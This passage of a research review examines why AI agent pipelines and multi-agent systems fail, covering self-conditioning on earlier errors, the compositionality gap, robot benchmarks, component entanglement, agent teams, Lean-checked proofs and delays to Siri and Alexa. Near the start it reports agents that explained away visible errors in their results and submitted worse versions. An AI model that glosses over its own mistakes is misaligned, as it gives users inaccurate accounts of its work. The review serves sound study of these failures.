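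The stages also differ in how easily agents can judge their own work. For locating body points, agents had labelled images and a target error, and 9 of the 11 attempts that produced several versions ended with the best one. For tracking, they had no correct answers and had to invent their own checks. In 6 of the 8 tracking attempts with several versions, agents submitted something worse than an earlier version, and in 4 of the 8 it was worse than their first. They often displayed images of their results, as a scientist would, but then misread them or explained away visible errors. This weakness does more harm in a pipeline, because an undetected error in one stage is passed on to the next.

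These results come from one scientific analysis and six pipeline runs with detailed instructions. They are good evidence that both causes operated in those runs, but they don't show much about how large an effect either would have on newer agents or in other jobs.

### When a model's own mistakes make it worse

An earlier mistake can also harm the next step without giving it a wrong input. Sinha and colleagues found this in the task where a model looks up the number assigned to a word and adds it to a running total.

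Models made almost no errors when they did only lookups or only additions. When the researchers supplied each number and the model only had to add it to its own running total, accuracy declined slowly as the run went on. It declined faster in the full task, which also required lookups. Keeping a total therefore causes some of the loss by itself, and combining it with lookups causes more.

Sinha and colleagues also planted wrong answers in the model's history and found that these made new errors more likely. A completely correct history is an oracle substitution for everything the model had done so far. If accuracy still drops with that history, the cause must be the history's length or the position in the run. Any further drop when errors are put back must come from the errors.

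Very large models that answered without written reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but not when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

This differs from error propagation because each turn is scored against the total the model previously gave, even if that total was wrong. If the model wrongly gave 50 and the next number is 7, it gets credit for answering 57. The earlier mistake doesn't make this sum harder, yet a history full of mistakes makes the model more likely to get the sum wrong. A plausible reason is that language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

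With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models did not become less accurate after a history of errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewarded these models for correct answers, which may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still became less accurate after a history of errors, so writing out the steps is not enough to prevent the effect.

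Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one go. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't reliably do more than six, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100.

Self-conditioning is harder to show in agents doing realistic work, because researchers can't easily replace an agent's history with an error-free one. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that had repeated or built on their own earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. These figures are much weaker evidence than the adding experiment, because an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew how to do the step, rather than because the mistake is in its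 history.

### The compositionality gap

Before agents were common, researchers had seen a similar shortfall in language models on tasks with only two steps. In 2022, Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models often failed to combine two facts they could recall separately, and called this the *compositionality gap*. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of question in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025).

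One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions gives a book's title and asks for the year its author was born. A model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971, but give the wrong year when asked to go straight from the title to the date. They took the questions for which a model got both halves right and measured how often it got the combined question wrong. The series rule predicts a gap of zero, because the model has already answered both parts of each of these questions correctly.

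The gap was still large in 2025. On four kinds of question, with 100 examples of each, it fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. But each increase in size helped less than the last, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) did not help at all. Reasoning models had smaller gaps, and the difference was greater for OpenAI's models (49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini) than for DeepSeek's (41% without reasoning and 31% with it). These comparisons are between different models, so training or other features may account for some of the improvement.

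Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined the internal calculations of a small Llama 3 model to see whether it finds the intermediate answer before the final one. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, they could detect the English opposite partway through the calculation. But they found no trace of the director when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, even when it got the year right. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether a trace of the intermediate answer appeared. A person would have to identify the director first, but the model can apparently learn to go directly from the film to the year. Testing the parts separately may therefore measure skills that the model doesn't use in the combined task.

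Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so they could not have seen the combined answer in their original training data. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real.

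Newer models are much better than older ones at combining real facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34% right. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

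These percentages show a large improvement on the same questions, but they aren't compositionality gaps, because Greenblatt counted all the questions, including those for which a model may not have known one of the facts. There is a small chance that Gemini 3 Pro's scores are much too high, because its reasoning can't be fully switched off. Greenblatt marked answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but some answers may have relied on hidden reasoning.

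Greenblatt got the best results by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more computation before it answers. In another test, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables containing all the facts. When the prompt also repeated the question and tables, the model answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step questions. Much of the difficulty in the original test therefore seems to come from recalling each fact at the right moment rather than from following a chain.

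An agent can usually avoid the problem by writing down the intermediate answer. The gap is more likely to matter when an agent has to reply quickly or doesn't notice that a question has two steps.

### Robots that remember and act

The compositionality gap compares the same facts alone and together. Tests of physical tasks can seldom match the parts to the whole so closely. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, introduced Mind2Act World, a set of 30 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms. The tasks fall into three groups of ten:

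- Memory and reasoning tasks need only simple handling. In one, the robot turns over cards two at a time to find matching pairs.
- Physical execution tasks state exactly what to do, but doing it is hard. In one, the robot sets up a row of dominoes that must topple in sequence and ring a bell.
- Combined tasks need both. In one, the robot adds ingredients to a pot in an order it has to remember, watches the temperature, and turns the heat down at the right time.

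The best system was GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that controlled the robot through software tools. It succeeded in 52.7% of the memory and reasoning episodes, 39.0% of the physical ones and 12.0% of the combined ones, with 300 episodes in each group. If a combined task needed one independent success of each kind, the expected rate would be 0.527 × 0.390, or about 21%, and the integration gap would be about 9 points.

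Huang and colleagues offer the product only as a reference, and it shouldn't be relied on because the combined tasks are longer and differ from the memory and physical tasks. A scripted demonstration takes 100 seconds on average for a combined task, compared with 59 for a memory task and 24 for a physical one. A longer task may need several successes of each kind. If it needed two physical successes and one memory success, the product would be 8%, and 12% would be surprisingly good.

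Each task also comes in three levels of difficulty, and comparing them shows how much task length may matter. These are GPT-6 Astra's success rates. Each measured rate is based on 100 episodes.

| Level | Memory (%) | Physical (%) | Product (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 | 44 | 28 | 26 |
| Medium | 50 | 39 | 20 | 7 |
| Hard | 44 | 34 | 15 | 3 |

At the easy level, the combined rate almost exactly matched the product of the separate rates. The gap appeared at the harder levels, where many combined tasks add more operations, such as extra meal orders or more shapes to draw. If a hard combined task needed two successes of each kind, the product would be about 2%, close to the 3% that GPT-6 Astra achieved. The benchmark doesn't establish how many successes each task needs, but the added operations may explain most of the gap, leaving little due to any special difficulty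 in combining skills.

Multiplying the separate success rates can also underestimate combined success. Huang and colleagues trained six other systems on demonstrations of the tasks. One of them, π0.5, succeeded in 3.5% of memory episodes and 12.0% of physical ones, which predicts a combined success rate of 0.4%. Its actual rate was 3.6%, about nine times higher. Most of these successes came at the easy level, where a combined task may involve only one order or item and so require hardly any memory.

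Averages over ten tasks also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 39% on physical tasks combines rates of 43% to 100% on five tasks with zero on the other five. Those five failed tasks all require the robot to keep adjusting while it touches something. A combined task that includes such a movement will fail however well the model remembers the instructions. Half of GPT-6 Astra's 36 successes on combined tasks came from assembling meals from a conveyor belt. It completed 60% of those episodes, compared with 77% in a physical task with a similar pickup.

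Memory was similarly uneven. GPT-6 Astra almost always succeeded at matching cards, which stay where they are. It never succeeded at unstacking steamer baskets and restoring their original order, a task in which the robot's own actions keep changing what it has to remember. Poor handling of the baskets may partly explain this failure, since some of the trained systems with very weak memory completed the task.

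Huang and colleagues conclude that combining reasoning and action is the main open problem, but their analysis of failures only partly supports this. For three systems, they classified every failed episode by its first unrecoverable error. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's failures were errors of physical execution, such as dropping an object. Only 6–11% of each system's failures were errors in connecting action and reasoning, such as continuing without checking that a step had worked. That range covers all three groups of tasks, but the combined tasks alone show a similar pattern. Most attempts ended in the first few steps, and hardly any earned much credit for partial progress.

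Counting only the first error hides problems that would have appeared later. The trained system InternW0 got further than most in the cooking task, but in 271 of 300 episodes it turned on the heat before all the ingredients were in the pot. Other systems might make the same kind of mistake if they could grasp the jars. So far, the results mainly show that unreliable single steps stop most long tasks before the robot can try to coordinate them.

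The harness may also have limited GPT-6 Astra's performance. The agent gave up in 460 of its 900 episodes, often after the motion-planning software had rejected the positions it requested. In 264 of the failures, it had used no more than 100 of its 150 permitted decisions. Better tools, or an instruction to retry, might have prevented some of these failures. However, the simulation paused while the model was thinking, which made the test easier. At the hard level of one task, the robot has to press a lit button within 2.6 seconds, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 9.2 seconds per request on physical tasks.

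Huang and colleagues plan oracle substitutions that could further narrow down why systems fail. One will give the system the information it would otherwise have to remember or work out, and another will let it call scripted movements instead of controlling the arms itself. If a system still fails with both kinds of help, it will be much harder to attribute the failure to its memory or its control of the arms.

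## Experiments that add, improve or replace a component

Horstmann and colleagues already had the correct answers, so they could feed them into a pipeline. Developers usually don't have them, so they try to improve a system by installing a better component, adding a new one, or dividing the job among several agents. Any of these changes can make the whole system worse. One common reason is *entanglement*, where changing one component alters how well the others work.

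### Better parts, worse systems

Entanglement was already a problem before language-model agents, when engineers built systems from small, separately trained models. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied systems in which one model's output feeds another. The paper calls a change a *self-defeating improvement* if the upstream model does better on its own test but a downstream model does worse, even after being retrained on its new inputs. The definition includes retraining because almost any model may do badly at first when its inputs change.

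Let L(w) be the average error of a downstream model w that works from the upstream model's output, and let L* be the lowest error that any system could reach from the original data. Let w† be the best conceivable downstream model for that upstream output, and w‡ the best one of the type the engineers have chosen. Then

L(w) − L* = (L(w†) − L*) + (L(w‡) − L(w†)) + (L(w) − L(w‡))

The three terms are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. A better upstream model can increase any of them.

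- *Upstream error* comes from information that the upstream model fails to pass on. Suppose a model describes photographs in a way that separates cats from dogs, and a new version does this better by giving all dogs nearly the same description. A downstream model that has to name the breed can no longer do so, however good it is.
- *Approximation error* arises when the downstream model is too simple. Suppose the upstream model places items on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. If the new positions are more accurate but only a curve can separate the classes, the straight line will do worse than before.
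- *Estimation error* comes from learning with limited data. Suppose the downstream model can draw curves but has only six labelled examples. If the more accurate positions call for a more complicated curve, six examples may be too few to find it.

When two upstream models feed a third, there is also a *compatibility error*, because the best version of one upstream model depends on what the other does. Suppose half of 100 emails are spam. The first filter catches 40 of the spam messages, the second catches the other ten, and neither flags a genuine email. A program that combines them catches all 50. If an engineer replaces the second filter with a copy of the first, the second filter's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the system now misses ten spam messages. Retraining the combining program can't help, because neither filter now distinguishes those ten messages from genuine mail.

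Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and two detectors use the estimates. The distance model works with disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images. Disparity is larger for nearer objects. The researchers trained the old model to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The new model reduced the average disparity error, which was the chosen test measure, from 1.28 to 1.21. The table shows how well the two types of detector then did, measured by average precision (higher is better).

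| Detector | Old distance model | New distance model | Correct distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The last column shows that more accurate distance estimates could have helped a great deal. But the new model's errors were smaller for near objects and larger for distant ones. Most cars are fairly far away, so the distance estimates the car detectors received had probably become less accurate.

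The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better. The trouble came from training the detectors on pedestrians at every distance, because the noisier data on distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1.

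### Correcting an image captioner

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A detector listed words for what it recognised in the picture. A language model, which never saw the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A ranking model then chose the best match. The researchers paid online workers to correct each stage's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and asked workers to rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

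| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Word detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Ranking model | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

Sometimes a correction made the caption worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to the phrase "a teddy bear in glasses". Correcting only the activities in the word lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, though this difference of seven images may be due to chance.

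On average, however, entanglement had little effect on the total gain. Correcting each of the three stages separately produced gains that add up to 27.5 points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. The main practical effect of entanglement was to mislead the designers, who had expected improving the detector to help most, when correcting the ranking model helped more.

Both of these studies are dated, since a single modern model can caption a photograph directly, but upstream error still affects language-model agents. The language model in a cascade has no access to the caller's audio, just as the caption writer had no access to the photograph. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, the speech recogniser with the lowest word error rate was less accurate than a rival on names, codes and other exact values. A developer who chose it for its better score could easily end up with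 a worse telephone agent.

The approximation and estimation terms apply less well to agents built on large language models, because the terms describe models that engineers retrain for one job. Developers seldom retrain a large language model when they change another part of an agent. They rewrite the model's instructions instead, and instructions that compensate for one model's tendencies may hinder the next model.

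### Adding instructions to a small model

Agent developers often add planning, memory and self-checking on the assumption that each will help. Liu (2026) tested this in *More Is Not Always Better* by running all 32 combinations of five components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Studies usually remove one component at a time instead, which can miss a component that helps only alongside another.

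Except for the tools, the components were short passages of instructions. The memory component instructed the model to keep track of the facts it had confirmed, and the reflection component instructed it to check after each step whether it had learned anything useful. The tasks came from HotpotQA, which has questions that require facts from more than one article, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. HotpotQA scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct answer.

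| Model and task | Tools alone | Best combination | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The top row averages ten runs and is the strongest result. The small model did better with tools alone in eight of those runs. Liu had singled out the tools-only condition after seeing one of the runs, but the difference remains statistically significant when that run is excluded.

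The other rows come from single runs. Comparing the best combination with all five exaggerates the penalty, because the highest score among so many combinations will partly reflect luck. Comparing tools alone with all five avoids this problem, and by that measure the penalty had already disappeared at 70B. For Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination that Liu tried scored about the same.

On the mathematics problems, the small model did best with tools, structured reasoning and reflection together. It reached 33% with tools and reflection, compared with 22% with tools alone. Liu's own results therefore contradict the claim that each addition to tools alone makes things worse, which Liu uses to argue that a developer who added one component at a time would never find the best combination.

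The study also provides less evidence of entanglement than it suggests. In one run on HotpotQA, structured reasoning lowered the score when Liu added it to tools alone, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when planning and reflection were already present. But that larger combination averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, so the reversal may well have been luck. A formula that gives each component a fixed effect explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. Much of this comes from the tools, whose instructions included the only standard way to submit an answer. Without the tools, no combination scored above 0.1.

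The study's main lesson is therefore just that extra instructions can distract a small model. Each task allowed at most four steps, so planning and memory had little chance to help. A memory that stores and retrieves records might also behave quite differently from an instruction to remember things.

### Five agents operating one telephone

Longer tasks can give the opposite result. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, 2026) built a system that operates Android phones by splitting the work among five agents, each of which calls a language model. One plans, one tracks progress, one records the state of the phone, one decides what to do next, and one turns the decision into taps and typing. Other mechanisms read typed text back from the screen, detect loops, and check that the goal has been met before the system stops.

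They tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks, such as adding events to a calendar, in 20 apps. The main comparisons used 90 of these tasks, with two runs each. A second benchmark, MobileMiniWoB++, has much shorter tasks that use simple controls on a single screen. The table gives the results for 62 of these tasks.

| Tasks completed (%) | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
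| One agent, no extra mechanisms | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| One agent, with the mechanisms | 53.3 | 78.2 |
| Five agents, with the mechanisms | 79.4 | 70.2 |

On AndroidWorld, dividing the work added 26 points and the other mechanisms added 12. The simplest agent also lacked the screenshots that the full system used, so the headline comparison of 79% with 42% doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. On the short tasks, the other mechanisms added 28 points, while dividing the work seemed to lower the score by 8, though that drop could be due to chance.

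It is less clear why dividing the work helped. Favreau and colleagues designed the five roles to stop a single agent from losing track of its progress or mixing up its plans with its records. But they classified only 12 of the single agent's 105 failures as this kind. The largest group, 31, came from misreading the screen or choosing the wrong thing on it. Dividing the work gained the equivalent of 47 successful runs, so it must have prevented other kinds of failure too. More computation may partly explain the gain, since the full system took a median of 281 seconds per task and the simplest agent took 137.

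Removing any one mechanism made no significant difference, although together the mechanisms clearly helped. One mechanism may catch an error that another has missed. A developer who removed them only one at a time might wrongly conclude that they were all useless.

Some agents also mattered much more than others. When the researchers used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for every agent except the one that decides what to do next, the system still completed 79% of tasks. When they used the small model for the deciding agent and a mix of cheap models for the others, success fell to 10%. They didn't test a weak model as the deciding agent with strong models in the other four roles.

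Favreau and colleagues then spent 27 rounds of development making the system more reliable. On new versions of all 116 tasks, it completed an average of 98.0% over three runs, and 94.0% of the tasks succeeded in all three. Some of the changes apply only when the goal contains particular wording, such as a request to delete something, so they may suit AndroidWorld better than other work. But the final system also improved by 7 points on the second benchmark, which the team had not used during development.

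### When a team beats one agent

If a team of agents gets more computation than a single agent, a developer can't tell whether the team would do better with the same amount. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and the same limit on total text. It tested nine models on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and type of team.

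There were four types of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated with each other. The fourth had a lead agent and also some direct discussion between agents.

| Tasks completed (%) | One agent | Team with a lead agent | Best type of team |
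|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 |

Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did about as well as single agents, but results ranged from 81% better in financial analysis to 70% worse in Minecraft. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of actions, so there was little to divide. In one example, an agent looked up a recipe and another checked the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could have done both instantly. The extra messages used up some of the text budget that the team needed for reasoning.

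Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On the two benchmarks with the fewest tasks, this rule was right for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, but its statistical support is weaker than they suggest. Their strictest test supports the finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well. It does not clearly support the separate effect that would show the benefit of teams shrinking as single agents do better. In a counterexample from Favreau and colleagues, dividing the work raised success from 53% to 79%, though without a fixed budget.

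Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how much more often the teams fail. Teams of separate agents failed on 63% of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

The models in this study are now old, and the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, about the length of a long magazine article. When a team shares so few tokens, every message uses up a noticeable part of the budget. The team might do better with a larger budget, particularly if its members can check one another's work.

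### A million steps with a vote at each

Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system that divides the Towers of Hanoi as finely as possible by giving each move to a separate call of a small model. It solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes about a million moves. In earlier tests of single reasoning models, success had fallen to zero beyond about six disks. MAKER's error rate per move stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks.

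The scheme combines von Neumann's idea of voting among unreliable parts with very small tasks, and the small tasks are what make the voting affordable. Suppose each agent makes m moves before the system takes a vote, and each move is right with probability p. Two agents can agree on the right answer only if both get the whole sequence right, which becomes rare as m grows. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost contains the factor

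1 / pᵐ⁻¹

When p is 0.999, this factor is 1 if agents make one move each, about 2.7 if they make 1,000, and about 22,000 if they make 10,000.

The team also tested whether different calls made the same mistakes. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, so discarding the long answers was also worthwhile.

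MAKER shows that, with careful organisation, a cheap model can complete a very long task. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in their main experiment, so it tests only the ability to carry out a plan, which they distinguish from the insight needed to make one.

Voting is also a weaker safeguard than a sound check, which never accepts a wrong answer, however many agents agree on it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of agent networks with sound checks, and treats MAKER as matching that theory only in structure.

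### Proofs by teams of agents

Mathematics offers checks of this kind. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI agents can write proofs that a computer verifies step by step. An agent can then try repeatedly and keep only what passes. If a single attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof of it. If a proof has 1,000 such steps, the agents need about 100,000 attempts. Without a check, the chance of getting all 1,000 right on the first attempt would be practically zero. Checking also lets agents work on separate parts of a proof without having to trust one another, because a mistake in one part can't go unnoticed and invalidate the parts that depend on it.

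It is harder to say how far such checks explain the success of a large agent team. One example is a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that solutions in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point at which they break down, in a finite time. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that Lean has confirmed it.

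In OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the agents reached their result about 88 hours after the start. Translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Because the reported verification came afterward, it can't explain how the agents kept such a long argument on track during the search. They may have used Lean on smaller pieces then, or checked one another's reasoning in ordinary mathematical language, but the published figures don't show whether they did either.

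Even a perfect checker gives limited help with a search, because it can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it will be useful for the final proof. Somebody has to choose a promising approach, and people did some of the groundwork. Scientific American traces an approach from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who worked on it with Anthropic's models. In August 2026, they used it to prove that the Euler equations, the frictionless version of the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down, and verified the proof in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that credit for the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute, and OpenAI denies having seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. It is therefore harder to judge how much of the plan the agents found for themselves than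 whether the proof is correct.

The scale of the effort may matter as much as its organisation. On the Navier–Stokes problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, ten times the total budget of an average attempt in the study by Kim and colleagues. Agents that do so much work between messages would spend a far smaller share of their effort on coordination. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

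The model was also new, and Axios reports that OpenAI described it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". No published comparison shows what one agent could have done with the same model and budget, so we can't tell how much the team of agents contributed. The result does show that thousands of agents can work on one problem without being overwhelmed by their errors and messages.

Verification has become much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put OpenAI's 166-page paper into Lean, assuming 800 hours per page, twenty times the effort for a page of an undergraduate textbook. Software took less than a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures human labour and the second measures elapsed time. Still, a check that takes less than a day is fast enough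 for agent teams to use often.

Few other jobs allow as much trial and error as proving theorems, where a failed attempt wastes only computation and the next agent can start from the last result that passed. A telephone agent that changes the wrong order has already altered the customer's records, and a correctly written database request can still make the wrong change. Software development is in between because agents can run tests and undo changes, but a program can pass every test and still fail to do what its users need.

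## Failures recorded in deployed assistants and agent logs

Experiments can show how joining components goes wrong, but not which failures developers and customers encounter. Product histories and ag
logs provide some evidence of that. Apple and Amazon both announced that they would add language models to voice assistants that could already set timers, play music and switch on lights. Both took well over a year after the first announcement to release the upgraded assistants.

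### Siri, promised in 2024 and released in 2026

Apple said in 2024 that Siri would soon understand a user's personal context and know what the apps on a device could do. In March 2025 it postponed these features indefinitely, and AppleInsider reports that Mike Rockwell replaced John Giannandrea as head of Siri the same month. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, discussed the delay with The Wall Street Journal that June. Peters, in *Craig Federighi confirms Apple’s first attempt at an AI Siri wasn’t good*, quotes him as saying, "This just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product." Federighi also told Tom's Guide that Apple had planned two versions of the architecture, and that the first couldn't reach the quality customers expected.

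Rockwell gave journalists a fuller account in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’*, Apple had a working version in 2025 that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". The team felt it fell short of their vision, so they rebuilt the assistant from scratch. Sha reports in *Apple Just Explained Why Siri AI in iOS 27 Took so Long* that the 2025 version added tool calling on top of the old assistant.

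The two executives gave somewhat different reasons. Federighi said the first version was unreliable, while Rockwell said it worked but wasn't ambitious enough. Neither said which part failed, or how often. The most specific account of a problem with how Siri's parts were combined is second-hand. Bloomberg reported in August 2025, citing people with knowledge of a staff meeting, that Federighi had blamed a hybrid design in which one system handled Siri's existing commands and another, built on a language model, handled the new requests.

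Fortune (2026) reports that Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's AI and unveiled the new Siri in June. In July, Smith's *iOS 27 preview* (2026) called it practical but plain. Apple released it to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026).

The Google agreement makes the delay harder to interpret, because it suggests Apple's own language models may have been too weak. If so, the delay was partly due to a poor component, and not only to the way Apple joined the components. The change of management and a reluctance to release another disappointing product may also have contributed. Apple's public statements don't separate these causes.

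### Alexa+ and its services

Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a language model in September 2023 but didn't announce the finished product, Alexa+, until February 2025. A month before the announcement, Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's work on general AI, told the Financial Times that Amazon still had to cut invented answers almost to zero and make the assistant faster and more reliable. Alexa already worked with a very large number of services, which received billions of requests a week, and the new model had to operate them quickly and at a reasonable cost.

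The paper reported that unnamed former employees also worried about invented answers, because even rare mistakes would happen many times a day at Amazon's scale. At a billion requests a week, a 99.9% reliable system still fails a million times.

The old Alexa matched most commands to fixed actions, so a request to turn on the kitchen light produced the same instruction every time. A language model has to choose the right tool and write the instruction itself, and it may not do this the same way each time. To address this, Amazon grouped services with instructions for using them into what it calls "experts", and the model chooses among them.

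Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026, after nearly a year of limited access. Prasad pointed to integration more directly than Apple has on the record, but he also mentioned speed and cost. A company may hold back a working assistant because its answers are too slow or too expensive.

### Labelling the logs of agent teams

An agent's log can record every message and tool call, so it is far more detailed than an executive's explanation. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in logs from teams of agents. They began with more than 150 runs of five systems, on tasks such as repairing software, solving mathematics problems and operating apps. The logs averaged over 15,000 lines. They read the logs without a fixed list of errors, noted what had gone wrong, and merged their notes into 14 kinds of failure.

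Three people then tested the definitions by labelling the same five runs separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, kappa was 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on five more, an average of 0.88. That is high, but it is based on ten runs labelled by people who had worked on the definitions together.

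People labelled some of a collection of over 200 runs, and OpenAI's model o1 labelled the rest. On the last five human-labelled runs, o1's agreement with the human labels was 0.77, and it found about 77% of the failures people had marked. The resulting shares come from the April 2025 version of the study. The final version, from October, covers 1,642 logs.

| Category | Share of failures (%) | Most common failures in the category (%) |
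|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8 | Repeating steps (17.1), not following the task (11.0), not recognising when to stop (9.8) |
| Coordination | 36.9 | Acting against its own reasoning (14.0), not asking for clarification (11.7), drifting off the task (7.2) |
| Checking | 21.3 | Stopping too early (7.8), missing or incomplete checks (6.8), incorrect checks (6.7) |

The category names can mislead. The most common failure in the "specification" group is repeating a step, although the name suggests badly written instructions. Few of the coordination failures are breakdowns in communication. Cases where one agent withheld information or ignored another made up less than 2% of all failures. The most common coordination failure, in which an agent acts against its own reasoning, can also happen to an agent working alone. So the table doesn't show that dividing the work among several agents caused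 most of the failures.

The share of failures attributed to checking probably understates the benefit of better checks, because Cemri and colleagues attribute a failure to the stage where it began, even if a later check should have caught it. In ChatDev, a team of agents that writes small programs, they added a check of whether the program met the task's goals, and the success rate rose by 15.6 points with the same model. Clearer descriptions of the agents' roles raised it by 9.4 points.

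### The labels in later studies

Other researchers have agreed less when labeling agents' failures. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people sorted failures into four categories derived from the list by Cemri and colleagues. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 on a form of kappa for more than two raters.

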